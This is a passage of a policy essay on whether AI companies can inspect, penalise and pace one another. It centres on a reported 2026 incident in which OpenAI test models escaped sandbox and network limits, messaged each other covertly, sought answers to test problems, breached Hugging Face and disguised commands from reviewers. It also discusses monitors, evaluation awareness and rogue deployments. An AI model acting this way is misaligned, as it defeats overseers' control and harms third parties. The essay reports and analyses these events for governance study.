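In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform lets developers store and share AI models. According to OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, with fewer safeguards than it applies to its public products. An internal research model that it never meant to release did most of the damage.

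The models were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They got round both restrictions, left messages for one another in a shared internal service, and looked for the answers to their test problems. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems, and 93 per cent of the problems discussed in the messages came from those 198. The models took control of several Hugging Face servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They later gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible.

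As in the example, OpenAI had skipped a safeguard. It already monitored the written reasoning of many of its models for signs of dangerous behaviour, but not in these tests. It says the monitoring system it had in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. Staff had also noticed an agent using the messages and the internet in late May.

OpenAI says the security company CrowdStrike helped validate its findings. Fortune (2026) reports that two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis, but that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The public therefore relies mainly on OpenAI's account of what happened in May and June.

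### What followed for OpenAI

OpenAI had to pause reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on the latest models it was preparing to release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold on 26 August, and the company reported significant costs and delays to its research. Hugging Face asked for $100 million worth of computing power and full records of what the models had done. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026).

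On 4 August a coalition of state attorneys general (2026) wrote that OpenAI might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, and asked it to preserve its documents. They also demanded that it stop the tests until it could show they were safe, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office. Later that month Alabama issued a subpoena, which the Alabama Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

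But business customers did not leave in visible numbers. Ramp, a company that manages business expenses, tracks what share of American firms pay for each developer's AI. OpenAI's share was 39.5 per cent in the last month before the incident (*Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*), 39.7 per cent in July (*Cracks in the AI Thesis*) and 39.8 per cent in August (*Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*). Anthropic's share rose from 42.4 to 43.5 and then 43.8 per cent over the same months, but it had been growing faster before the incident.

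These figures could miss a smaller shift because they count the businesses that pay each developer, not how much those businesses spend. Kharazian had earlier found, in *Anthropic's breakout month*, that 16 per cent of businesses paid both companies. Such a business could move work from OpenAI to Anthropic without cancelling either subscription.

### What followed for its rivals

OpenAI's competitors mostly faced the threat of new rules. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, two members of Congress announced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems. It would apply to companies earning at least $500 million a year from AI, with fines of up to $20 million a day, according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, one of the sponsors. The accident helped the sponsors argue for the bill but did not inspire it, since the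 draft is dated 13 July, before anyone had disclosed the intrusion (Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026). The bill also won't affect companies much unless Congress passes it.

The White House also completed its voluntary model-testing scheme, which can give the government access to models up to 30 days before release. Although this idea, too, was older than the accident, The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* says that incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic had strengthened the push for it.

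Companies that offer open-weight models, which anyone can download, feared a ban, although the models that attacked Hugging Face were not open-weight. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that within days Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and others signed a letter urging the government not to impose one. OpenAI and Google signed later, and Anthropic did not. A ban would have hurt some of OpenAI's competitors and helped others by removing cheap rivals.

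The accident also led competitors to uncover failures of their own. In response to OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its model Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Meta had confirmed a similar case. Willison writes that Google knew in July that its Gemini models had done the same kind of thing in May, but did not disclose this until the Wall Street Journal asked. Any damage to these companies' reputations came partly from their own conduct, so researchers could not attribute all of it to OpenAI's accident.

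Competitors could also gain from an accident, as OpenAI's pause gave them time to catch up or pull further ahead. Hugging Face used a Chinese model on its own computers to deal with the breach, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026).

Investors' reactions are harder to measure. In May, OpenAI and Anthropic were both still heading towards a stock-market listing, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). Google and Microsoft are listed, but they also have large businesses that have little to do with frontier models. This makes it hard to use Barnett and King's method to estimate what the incident cost OpenAI's closest rivals.

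### Arguments that shared fate is strong

Governments often regulate a whole industry because of what one company did. Barnett and King cite the American fund for cleaning up toxic waste dumps. The government could not determine which companies had filled the dumps, so it charged all chemical producers. Something similar began in AI before the Hugging Face incident. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model could find and exploit hidden security flaws in widely used software. By May the White House was considering a formal government role in vetting every company's new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

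The public may also fear all frontier models after one of them causes harm. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) asks whether the leading labs have crossed a "shared capability threshold". If they have, an accident at one company is a reasonable warning about the others. OpenAI expects many other developers' models to have comparable abilities soon, and writes that the risks need the whole industry's attention.

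A catastrophe could do far more damage than a break-in at Hugging Face. Barnett and King believe that chemical companies, too, worried more about another large disaster than about the modest accidents in their study. AI companies also need enormous investment, and a disaster could make investors reluctant to fund any of them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* estimates that about 40 per cent of the American stock market's value is tied to AI.

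### Arguments that it is weak

Business customers can switch between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models at minimal cost, according to Kharazian in *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*. In a press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Mark Beall, who runs the AI Policy Network, supports the Kill Switch Act partly because he thinks developers who can shut down their systems will win customers that competitors cannot. If he is right, an accident at a careless company would benefit its more careful competitors.

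One company's trouble can still hurt its rivals when customers can easily switch to them. Barnett and King cite an older study of car recalls, which found that when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors' shares lost more than the recalling company's. Drivers could have bought from General Motors instead, but investors evidently expected the recall to hurt it too.

The value of a lead is another reason for doubt, because a company may accept a greater risk of an accident to release its next model first. That makes it more tempted to skip safeguards and less willing to be inspected. But its lead comes at its rivals' expense, which gives them an additional reason to want it inspected.

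The hardest objection to answer is that the worst harms fall on outsiders. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's tests, and the victim could as easily have been a hospital. In nuclear power, the Price-Anderson Act makes every reactor owner help pay for a serious accident at another's plant, but AI companies have no such joint liability. A company also cannot lose more than it is worth, so the public bears a larger share of the loss as accidents get bigger, which weakens the argument from catastrophe.

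On the evidence of 2026, an accident at one AI company affects the others, but less than Three Mile Island affected other utilities. OpenAI's accident brought it delays and legal trouble, while its rivals mostly faced rules that might bind them later. Six companies signed the Joint Commitment in September, but they announced no penalties with it, so signing is weak evidence of how much they feared one another's accidents.

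### Evidence that would decide between them

Once OpenAI and Anthropic have public share prices, researchers could see how each company's price moves after an accident at the other. A fall would suggest that investors expect the accident to hurt both companies, while a rise would suggest that they expect customers to switch. One accident would not be enough, because so much other news affects share prices. Even with 92 accidents, Barnett and King could explain only 1 or 2 per cent of the price movements they studied.

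Spending records would help sooner. If businesses move their spending from the company at fault to a competitor, the industry loses little. If they use less AI altogether, every developer has a reason to care. Insurance premiums offer a similar test. After Bhopal, brokers complained that insurers were turning away any operation that involved chemicals, including harmless ones. An insurer that raised premiums for every AI developer after one company's accident, rather than only for the company at fault, would directly create shared fate.

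New laws matter too, but how much depends on whom they bind and what they cover. The attorneys general have pursued only OpenAI, while the Kill Switch Act would bind all the large developers. Even a law that applies to every company may miss the dangerous activity. For example, Europe's rules may not cover the internal model that OpenAI blames for the breach, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

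Even if researchers prove that one company's accident hurts its rivals, the losses may be too small to make skipping a safeguard unprofitable for the industry as a whole. In the five-firm example, the rivals lost 100 each and the industry still profited. To make the same comparison for AI, researchers would also need to know how much companies save by skipping safeguards, such as how much computing power OpenAI saved by leaving its monitors off during the July tests.

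## Can AI companies inspect and penalise one another?

An AI company that wants its rivals to be careful needs a way to find out what they are doing and a way to penalise breaches. Until 2026 the companies had little of either. They made promises to governments and wrote their own safety rules, but left outsiders to work out whether anyone was keeping them.

### The promises so far

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Their promises included having outsiders test their models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, and protecting their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. They intended to keep these promises until regulations covered the same issues, but the White House created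 no way to check whether they were keeping them.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check whether 16 companies had kept their eight commitments. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats, and looked for the answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 76 per cent of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

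The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, because they had signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

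These scores measure what companies disclose, which may differ from what they do. A company that guards its weights well but doesn't say so publicly scores zero. Scores can also be too high. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, in many cases because they made no models that produce either. So the study mostly shows that outsiders could confirm only about half of what the companies had promised, well over a year after most of them signed. In a broader assessment in December 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, graded eight developers on safety, and none got better than a C+.

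At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries made a more demanding promise. Each would publish a framework setting limits beyond which it considered risks intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those limits. But each company set its own limits and could change them later.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI said it would announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. Anthropic originally promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped that promise, citing competitors that had not made one, and committed instead to publishing regular reports on its models' risks. Google, by contrast, extended its framework in September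 2025 to cover models that manipulate people or interfere with attempts to shut them down.

If free riding is a problem, one would expect changes like OpenAI's and Anthropic's. A strict rule is a greater burden on a company when its rivals don't have one, and neither company could make its rivals adopt one.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The companies already have an association that might have inspected and penalised its members. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. It publishes technical reports on subjects such as how to put a safety framework into practice. In March 2025 its members also agreed to share information about flaws and worrying new abilities in their models, and about threats from people trying to misuse them.

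The Frontier Model Forum's six members at the end of 2024 were also the six highest scorers on the White House commitments. They averaged 74 per cent, against 41 for the other ten companies. This is the reverse of Responsible Care, which the dirtier chemical companies tended to join. Wang and colleagues counted Forum membership as evidence on a question about sharing information on risks, but that question accounts for only about 3 points of the 33-point gap. A more likely explanation is that the Forum's members are the biggest developers of frontier models. They had more safety work to describe and more people to describe it, and most of the other ten companies were never at the frontier.

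The Forum lets members warn one another privately. It has announced no inspections, grades or penalties, so a member that ignored its advice would risk little more than awkwardness with the other members.

### What an inspection would need

INPO's evaluators can enter a competitor's plant, watch the operators and study the records. An inspector of AI developers would need similar access to unreleased models, training records, logs of what the models do inside the company, and staff who feel free to talk.

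METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, came closest to this kind of inspection in early 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess whether AI agents working for these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read their raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The companies also shared non-public information on how they used and monitored their agents. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not yet make them very hard to stop.

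METR then wrote a private report for each company and a public one that no company had the right to veto. But a company could leave the pilot at any point before approving the release of its information, and METR would not have told the public that it had left. Companies could also redact non-public details. METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected how hard it pushed back on these redactions, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

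That last concession removes much of what makes INPO effective, because INPO's grades embarrass chief executives by comparing them with their peers. METR could not easily have embarrassed a company this way when it needed that company's permission for the next assessment.

#### Borrowing staff from rivals

METR's evaluators did not come from competing developers, whereas INPO fills much of each team with people on loan from other utilities. These people know where to look for problems, and they take useful ideas back to their own plants. In AI, this sharing of ideas is a drawback, because a Google engineer who spent two weeks studying Anthropic's training runs might learn methods that are very valuable to Google and could not forget them on returning to work.

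One possible compromise is to divide the inspection. Engineers from rival companies could examine how a developer secures its computers and monitors its agents, since every company benefits if the others copy good practice in these areas. Only independent evaluators would see how it trains its models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists protocols the company has drawn up for outside assessors, covering secure on-site work, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period could keep an independent evaluator from going straight to a competitor, but it would not help with engineers on loan from a competitor, because they are supposed to return to their employer.

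Staff numbers should not be the obstacle. If an industry body inspected a dozen developers twice a year, it might send 20 people, about as many as INPO sends to a nuclear site, for six weeks each time. That would take 2,880 person-weeks a year, or about 60 full-time inspectors. Quarterly inspections would need about 120. INPO employs 300 people.

#### Who sets the scope

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how the terms of access limit what outside inspectors can learn. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later. This excluded earlier incidents during training and the models' later takeover of OpenAI's own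 systems. The investigators could therefore describe in detail what the models did, but had little chance of finding out how training had made them behave that way.

OpenAI was otherwise generous. It had planned a two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice when they found gaps in their data, and it gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. METR also acknowledged worrying, as any investigator that depends on invitations must, that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting anyone in.

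METR has since asked for much broader access when serious incidents occur. It wants independent researchers to lead or review the investigations, run the models involved and analyse the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. By then it had documented 44 cases in which developers' agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

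### Why a model is harder to inspect than a reactor

A nuclear inspector can compare a pump with the same type of pump at another plant, and this year's unplanned shutdowns with last year's. AI developers replace their models every few months, so an inspector's grade may describe a model that nobody uses any more. METR dealt with part of this problem by assessing each company as a whole, which it can do regularly whether or not a new model is coming out. But to rank companies, inspectors would also need tests that every developer accepted as fair, and developers would have to keep the questions out of their training data.

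Models may also notice that they are being tested. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, found in joint work with OpenAI that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how they behave. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) refers to this finding. INPO may have faced a similar problem at Peach Bottom, where operators who slept on duty may have behaved differently when they knew inspectors were present.

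In some ways a model is easier to catch than an operator. Inspectors can run it thousands of times under slightly different conditions, or read the logs of its ordinary work instead of staging a test. But they need to be able to trust the logs. In about 7 per cent of the Hugging Face transcripts that METR evaluated, agents disguised some of the commands they ran, although only on a small scale. There were also too many long transcripts for three people to read, so they had to rely on AI agents that were often unreliable.

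### The dismissals at OpenAI

An inspector also depends on what employees feel able to say. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information and broken the trust their work required. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). In a later statement, the company said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It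 did not publish the specific violations.

The three gave their own account on 8 October, in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies and in posts online. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI's reason was her access to an executive's email. The company had given her this access for recruiting, and she said she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable by monitors. The letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. It also denies that any of the three leaked information about OpenAI's latest model to the press.

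Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle its secrets, and the three had an obvious interest in presenting their conduct as ordinary work. But whichever account is right, Korbak and colleagues raise a problem for inspection when they write that OpenAI was developing its internal policies "in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation. If employees learn where the limits are only when a colleague is dismissed, the cautious ones will tell inspectors as little as possible. An inspection scheme would need written rules, agreed in advance, on what staff may tell an evaluator or an engineer from another company, and protection for staff who follow them.

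#### What OpenAI allowed next

The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as a reason to stop working with METR. Instead, on 16 November OpenAI announced a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would place staff inside the company as "embedded assessors".

Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to examine whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them or their successors under control, both in training and when OpenAI's staff use the models. Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's tests detect deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo's team alone will put in about 100 person-weeks, close to the 120 that INPO might spend on a nuclear site. Apollo has also secured the right to tell the public about the conditions and limits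 of its work, so if OpenAI narrowed its access, the public might find out.

But OpenAI's assessors work within an agreed scope, whereas a utility does not negotiate what INPO may look at. In September, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee level" access, after a similar pledge from Anthropic. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), many safety researchers thought the pilot fell far short of this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to run the pilot. He thought it might plausibly satisfy the Joint Commitment, but not Altman's earlier, stronger promise.

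All six companies have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). These are the first deadlines attached to the Joint Commitment. They will make it easier to see which companies have done nothing, but a company that hires its own auditor can still choose a lenient one.

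### What a bad inspection could cost

If inspectors find that a developer has skipped a safeguard, the simplest penalty is publicity, which needs no legal power. It works only if someone is willing to name the company, and that is difficult for an evaluator such as METR, which depends on goodwill and has no guaranteed right to return. Researchers such as Wang and colleagues can rank companies freely because they use only public documents, but for the same reason they will not find a breach that a company has hidden.

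An industry body could also withdraw a certificate. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study of how to protect AI developers from theft and sabotage, sketches such a scheme. Outside auditors would check each company, and a committee could demand corrections, suspend or remove its certificate, and publish the failure. Mitch and colleagues rate likely compliance as medium-low. Companies would have little reason to join apart from their reputations, so the body would be tempted to set easy standards. But they suggest that companies might follow these standards more sincerely than government rules if they had helped to write them. Responsible Care gives reason to doubt this, since American chemical companies wrote its codes themselves and polluted no less.

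The certificate would matter more if customers insisted on it. Carmakers' demands helped push the chemical industry towards outside audits. The largest potential customer for AI is the government, and OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed that federal agencies stop using frontier systems that have not had a recognized safety evaluation. Mitch and colleagues expect developers to comply better with a federal purchasing rule than with an industry certificate, though a developer could escape the rule by giving up government work.

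AI has no equivalent of the nuclear insurer NEIL, but insurers could charge careless developers more and may become interested in how developers manage risk. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on nuclear operators in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that thorough records of good governance can reduce a company's liability and make insurance easier to get.

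Courts may be able to punish a company that never joined the scheme. Under American negligence law, someone who causes harm by failing to take reasonable care is liable, and judges often look at an industry's standards to decide what was reasonable. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI standards therefore already have some legal force. A company can be liable even if its whole industry is equally careless. In a 1932 case, a court held a tugboat's owner responsible for lost cargo because the boat had no working radio receiver, even though tugboats commonly went without one. A receiver cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved.

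If the planned Standards Authority published a rule on monitoring models during tests, the victim of another break-in could use it in court against any developer that had ignored it. This would give the body some power over outsiders, but its members could be sued too, which gives them a reason to write vague rules. Canadian chemical companies worried that Responsible Care could be used against them in this way. Victims can also sue for negligence only after somebody has been harmed, and they must prove that the missing safeguard caused the harm.

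### The state laws

Three American states have begun to supply part of the government backstop that the companies' own schemes lack. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

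New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require large developers to have an annual independent audit, which no other state required when Illinois passed the bill, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

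These laws solve one problem with the promises of 2023 and 2024. A company that publishes a framework and then ignores it can now face a penalty in California, whether or not its competitors object. But the company still writes the framework, and the state, like Responsible Care's auditors, mostly checks whether the company follows it. A company that finds its own limit inconvenient can revise the framework, as long as it does so openly.

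The fines are also small for companies of this size. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of the revenue threshold in New York's law. It would not deter a developer that saved $10 million by skipping a safeguard, even if the state caught every breach. The reporting rules and audits may therefore matter more than the fines, because they produce evidence that courts, customers and insurers can use.

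OpenAI wants Congress to base a national law on these three states' requirements, and then to override state laws that cover the same risks. Under its proposal, CAISI, the federal testing office, would eventually have to evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend safeguards, and the developer would have to publish the findings. But CAISI could not block a release, whereas the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can keep a reactor shut. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

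## Can an industry body slow AI development, and bind those outside it?

California, New York and Illinois regulate how large AI developers manage risk, but a developer can still build its next model as fast as it likes. In 2026 many employees of these companies began to say that the speed itself was a danger. An industry body that tried to reduce this danger would have to persuade its members to slow down, and it would also have to deal with developers that never joined.

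### What the precedents asked members to give up

INPO does not ask utilities to generate less electricity. In 2026 it was advising them on getting more power out of existing reactors, renewing licences and building new plants, according to Gallier. Responsible Care did not limit growth either, and its Canadian members increased their output while following its codes.

The biologists of 1974 did stop work, but only on two kinds of experiment and only for seven months. Slowing down would be a bigger sacrifice for AI companies, because they compete largely on who has the best model. In the five-firm example, a firm gained 7 by skipping a safeguard and 57 by secretly breaking a pause. A slowdown also affects companies differently depending on their position in the race. If five companies all stop for six months, the leader is still ahead at the end, while the company in third place has lost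 six months in which it might have caught up. INPO never had to settle disputes over this, because American utilities weren't trying to overtake one another.

### What AI companies have said about pace

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to back an international effort to build the technology and institutions that a deliberate slowdown of automated AI research would require.

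The open letter is a request to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one, as Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they did not want a pause.

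By that evening 546 of Anthropic's staff had signed, about 10 per cent of its workforce. OpenAI had 350 signatures (roughly 3 per cent) and Google 199 (roughly 2 per cent). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies, but Mowshowitz found xAI conspicuously absent. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the wording played down the danger.

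The statement commits nobody to anything, but it is useful as evidence because senior people at rival companies publicly gave the same reason for not slowing down: intense pressure from one another.

#### Amodei's three steps

In September, Amodei went further in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that companies had to improve their models more slowly, but did not have to stop training them. His first reason was that, since about the summer, AI had been speeding up the work of building the next AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that a group of agents as misaligned as those that broke into Hugging Face, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet.

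His plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of an employee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors. But that step concerns inspection, and a company could carry it out in full without slowing down. The limits on speed are in the second step, and Amodei wrote that some forms of it are legally difficult and would need the government's support. Competitors that agree to hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law.

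Dave Karpf objected to leaving the question with the industry. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position has less to fear from a slowdown that applies to everyone. But Karpf also reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably, although a slowdown would have denied their companies a chance to catch up. Their praise didn't commit them to anything, so it doesn't show that they would have accepted a limit.

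By November, Amodei was asking for legislation. The law he proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) would set "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement and require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Anthropic had voluntarily taken what he described as first steps towards this framework.

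#### Altman at the Security Council

Altman told the UN Security Council on 23 September that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable and that companies should not train a model without a strong case that it would stay under human control. He also said that OpenAI had "unilaterally slowed down in the past" and would do so again (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). In the remarks Stanciuc reports, Altman did not say what would trigger the next slowdown or how long it might last.

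### Promises, decisions and joint halts

A company can promise to slow down under certain conditions, slow down on its own, or stop together with its rivals. AI companies have made many conditional promises and have sometimes slowed down on their own.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a conditional promise in November. Each company would adopt "common limits" on how advanced its models could become, and would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. A company that makes this promise gives up nothing until it reaches a limit, possibly before its competitors do. Competition had already led Anthropic to give up its promise to pause training.

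A few days after Altman's speech, Reuters reported that one company, OpenAI, had shelved a model it had planned to release in October, GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 28 September). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. Earlier that month, OpenAI had said it would at first limit the strongest hacking abilities of another model, Astra, to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

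These decisions deserve some credit, because a company that was about to sell shares gave up or delayed something it could have sold. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and could have changed its mind without asking anyone. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the shelving may have affected which model its customers got that autumn more than how fast the company advanced. OpenAI also paused some training after the Hugging Face break-in, though Axios reported that Altman said the incident had forced it to.

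No group of AI companies had announced a joint halt to training by early December 2026. Such a halt would need an agreed start, a definition of what stops, a way to detect cheating and a condition for ending. The recombinant DNA biologists could rely on publication to expose cheating, but an AI company can use an unpublished training method to improve its products for years.

### What two rivals agreed to keep secret

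The closest thing to joint restraint in 2026 concerned codebreaking. Anthropic and OpenAI were each testing models they had not released when their researchers discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that keep internet traffic secure. The two companies disclosed this in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). They did not name the affected systems, but said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer standards meant to resist quantum computers.

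Both companies restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They are also adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

They did not say that they would stop looking for weaknesses or delete any model. The New York Times reported in early December that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked them to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with it. The joint statement defends continued testing on the grounds that finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act. It also cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

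The government had a large part in this. Both companies reported the weaknesses to it and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. On 2 December, three federal bodies announced that American companies had made the discoveries and said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. In its own notice the same day, the NSA, one of the three, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the companies and officials coordinated their efforts to calm fears after a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets.

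The agreement was easy to keep by the standards of industry self-regulation. Neither company would win customers by publishing a way to break encryption, and both depend on the encryption themselves. They have moved up the replacement of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. Only two companies had to agree, and each would know at once if the other published. The government also already knew what both had found.

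A pause in training has none of these advantages. A company could profit from breaking it, and the breach would probably go unnoticed for some time. The biologists of 1974 stopped their experiments and explained the danger to everyone, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI continued their research and withheld the dangerous part of the results.

This kind of secrecy has a drawback that INPO's critics would recognize. The Rupture Brief complains that only two AI companies and the officials they consult now know where the internet's cryptography fails. Other organizations have to decide how urgently to replace their systems without knowing which ones are weak.

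### What a pacing rule would measure

A body that limits the speed of AI development has to measure that speed. The usual proposal is to count training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Thomas would set his threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and Amodei also used a compute threshold when he called for compulsory testing in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published before the summer's incidents. Compute is attractive because it depends on chips and electricity, which a company cannot easily hide.

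Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave reasons to doubt this measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He wrote that better algorithms had contributed most to the recent growth in models' abilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said in a post that some of these models advanced the frontier and that many used far less than 10²⁶, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

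Thomas's threshold might therefore miss most of a leading company's models. Anthropic would still have to join his regulator if even one of its models reached the threshold, but a newcomer with good algorithms might keep all its models below it.

#### Pretraining loss

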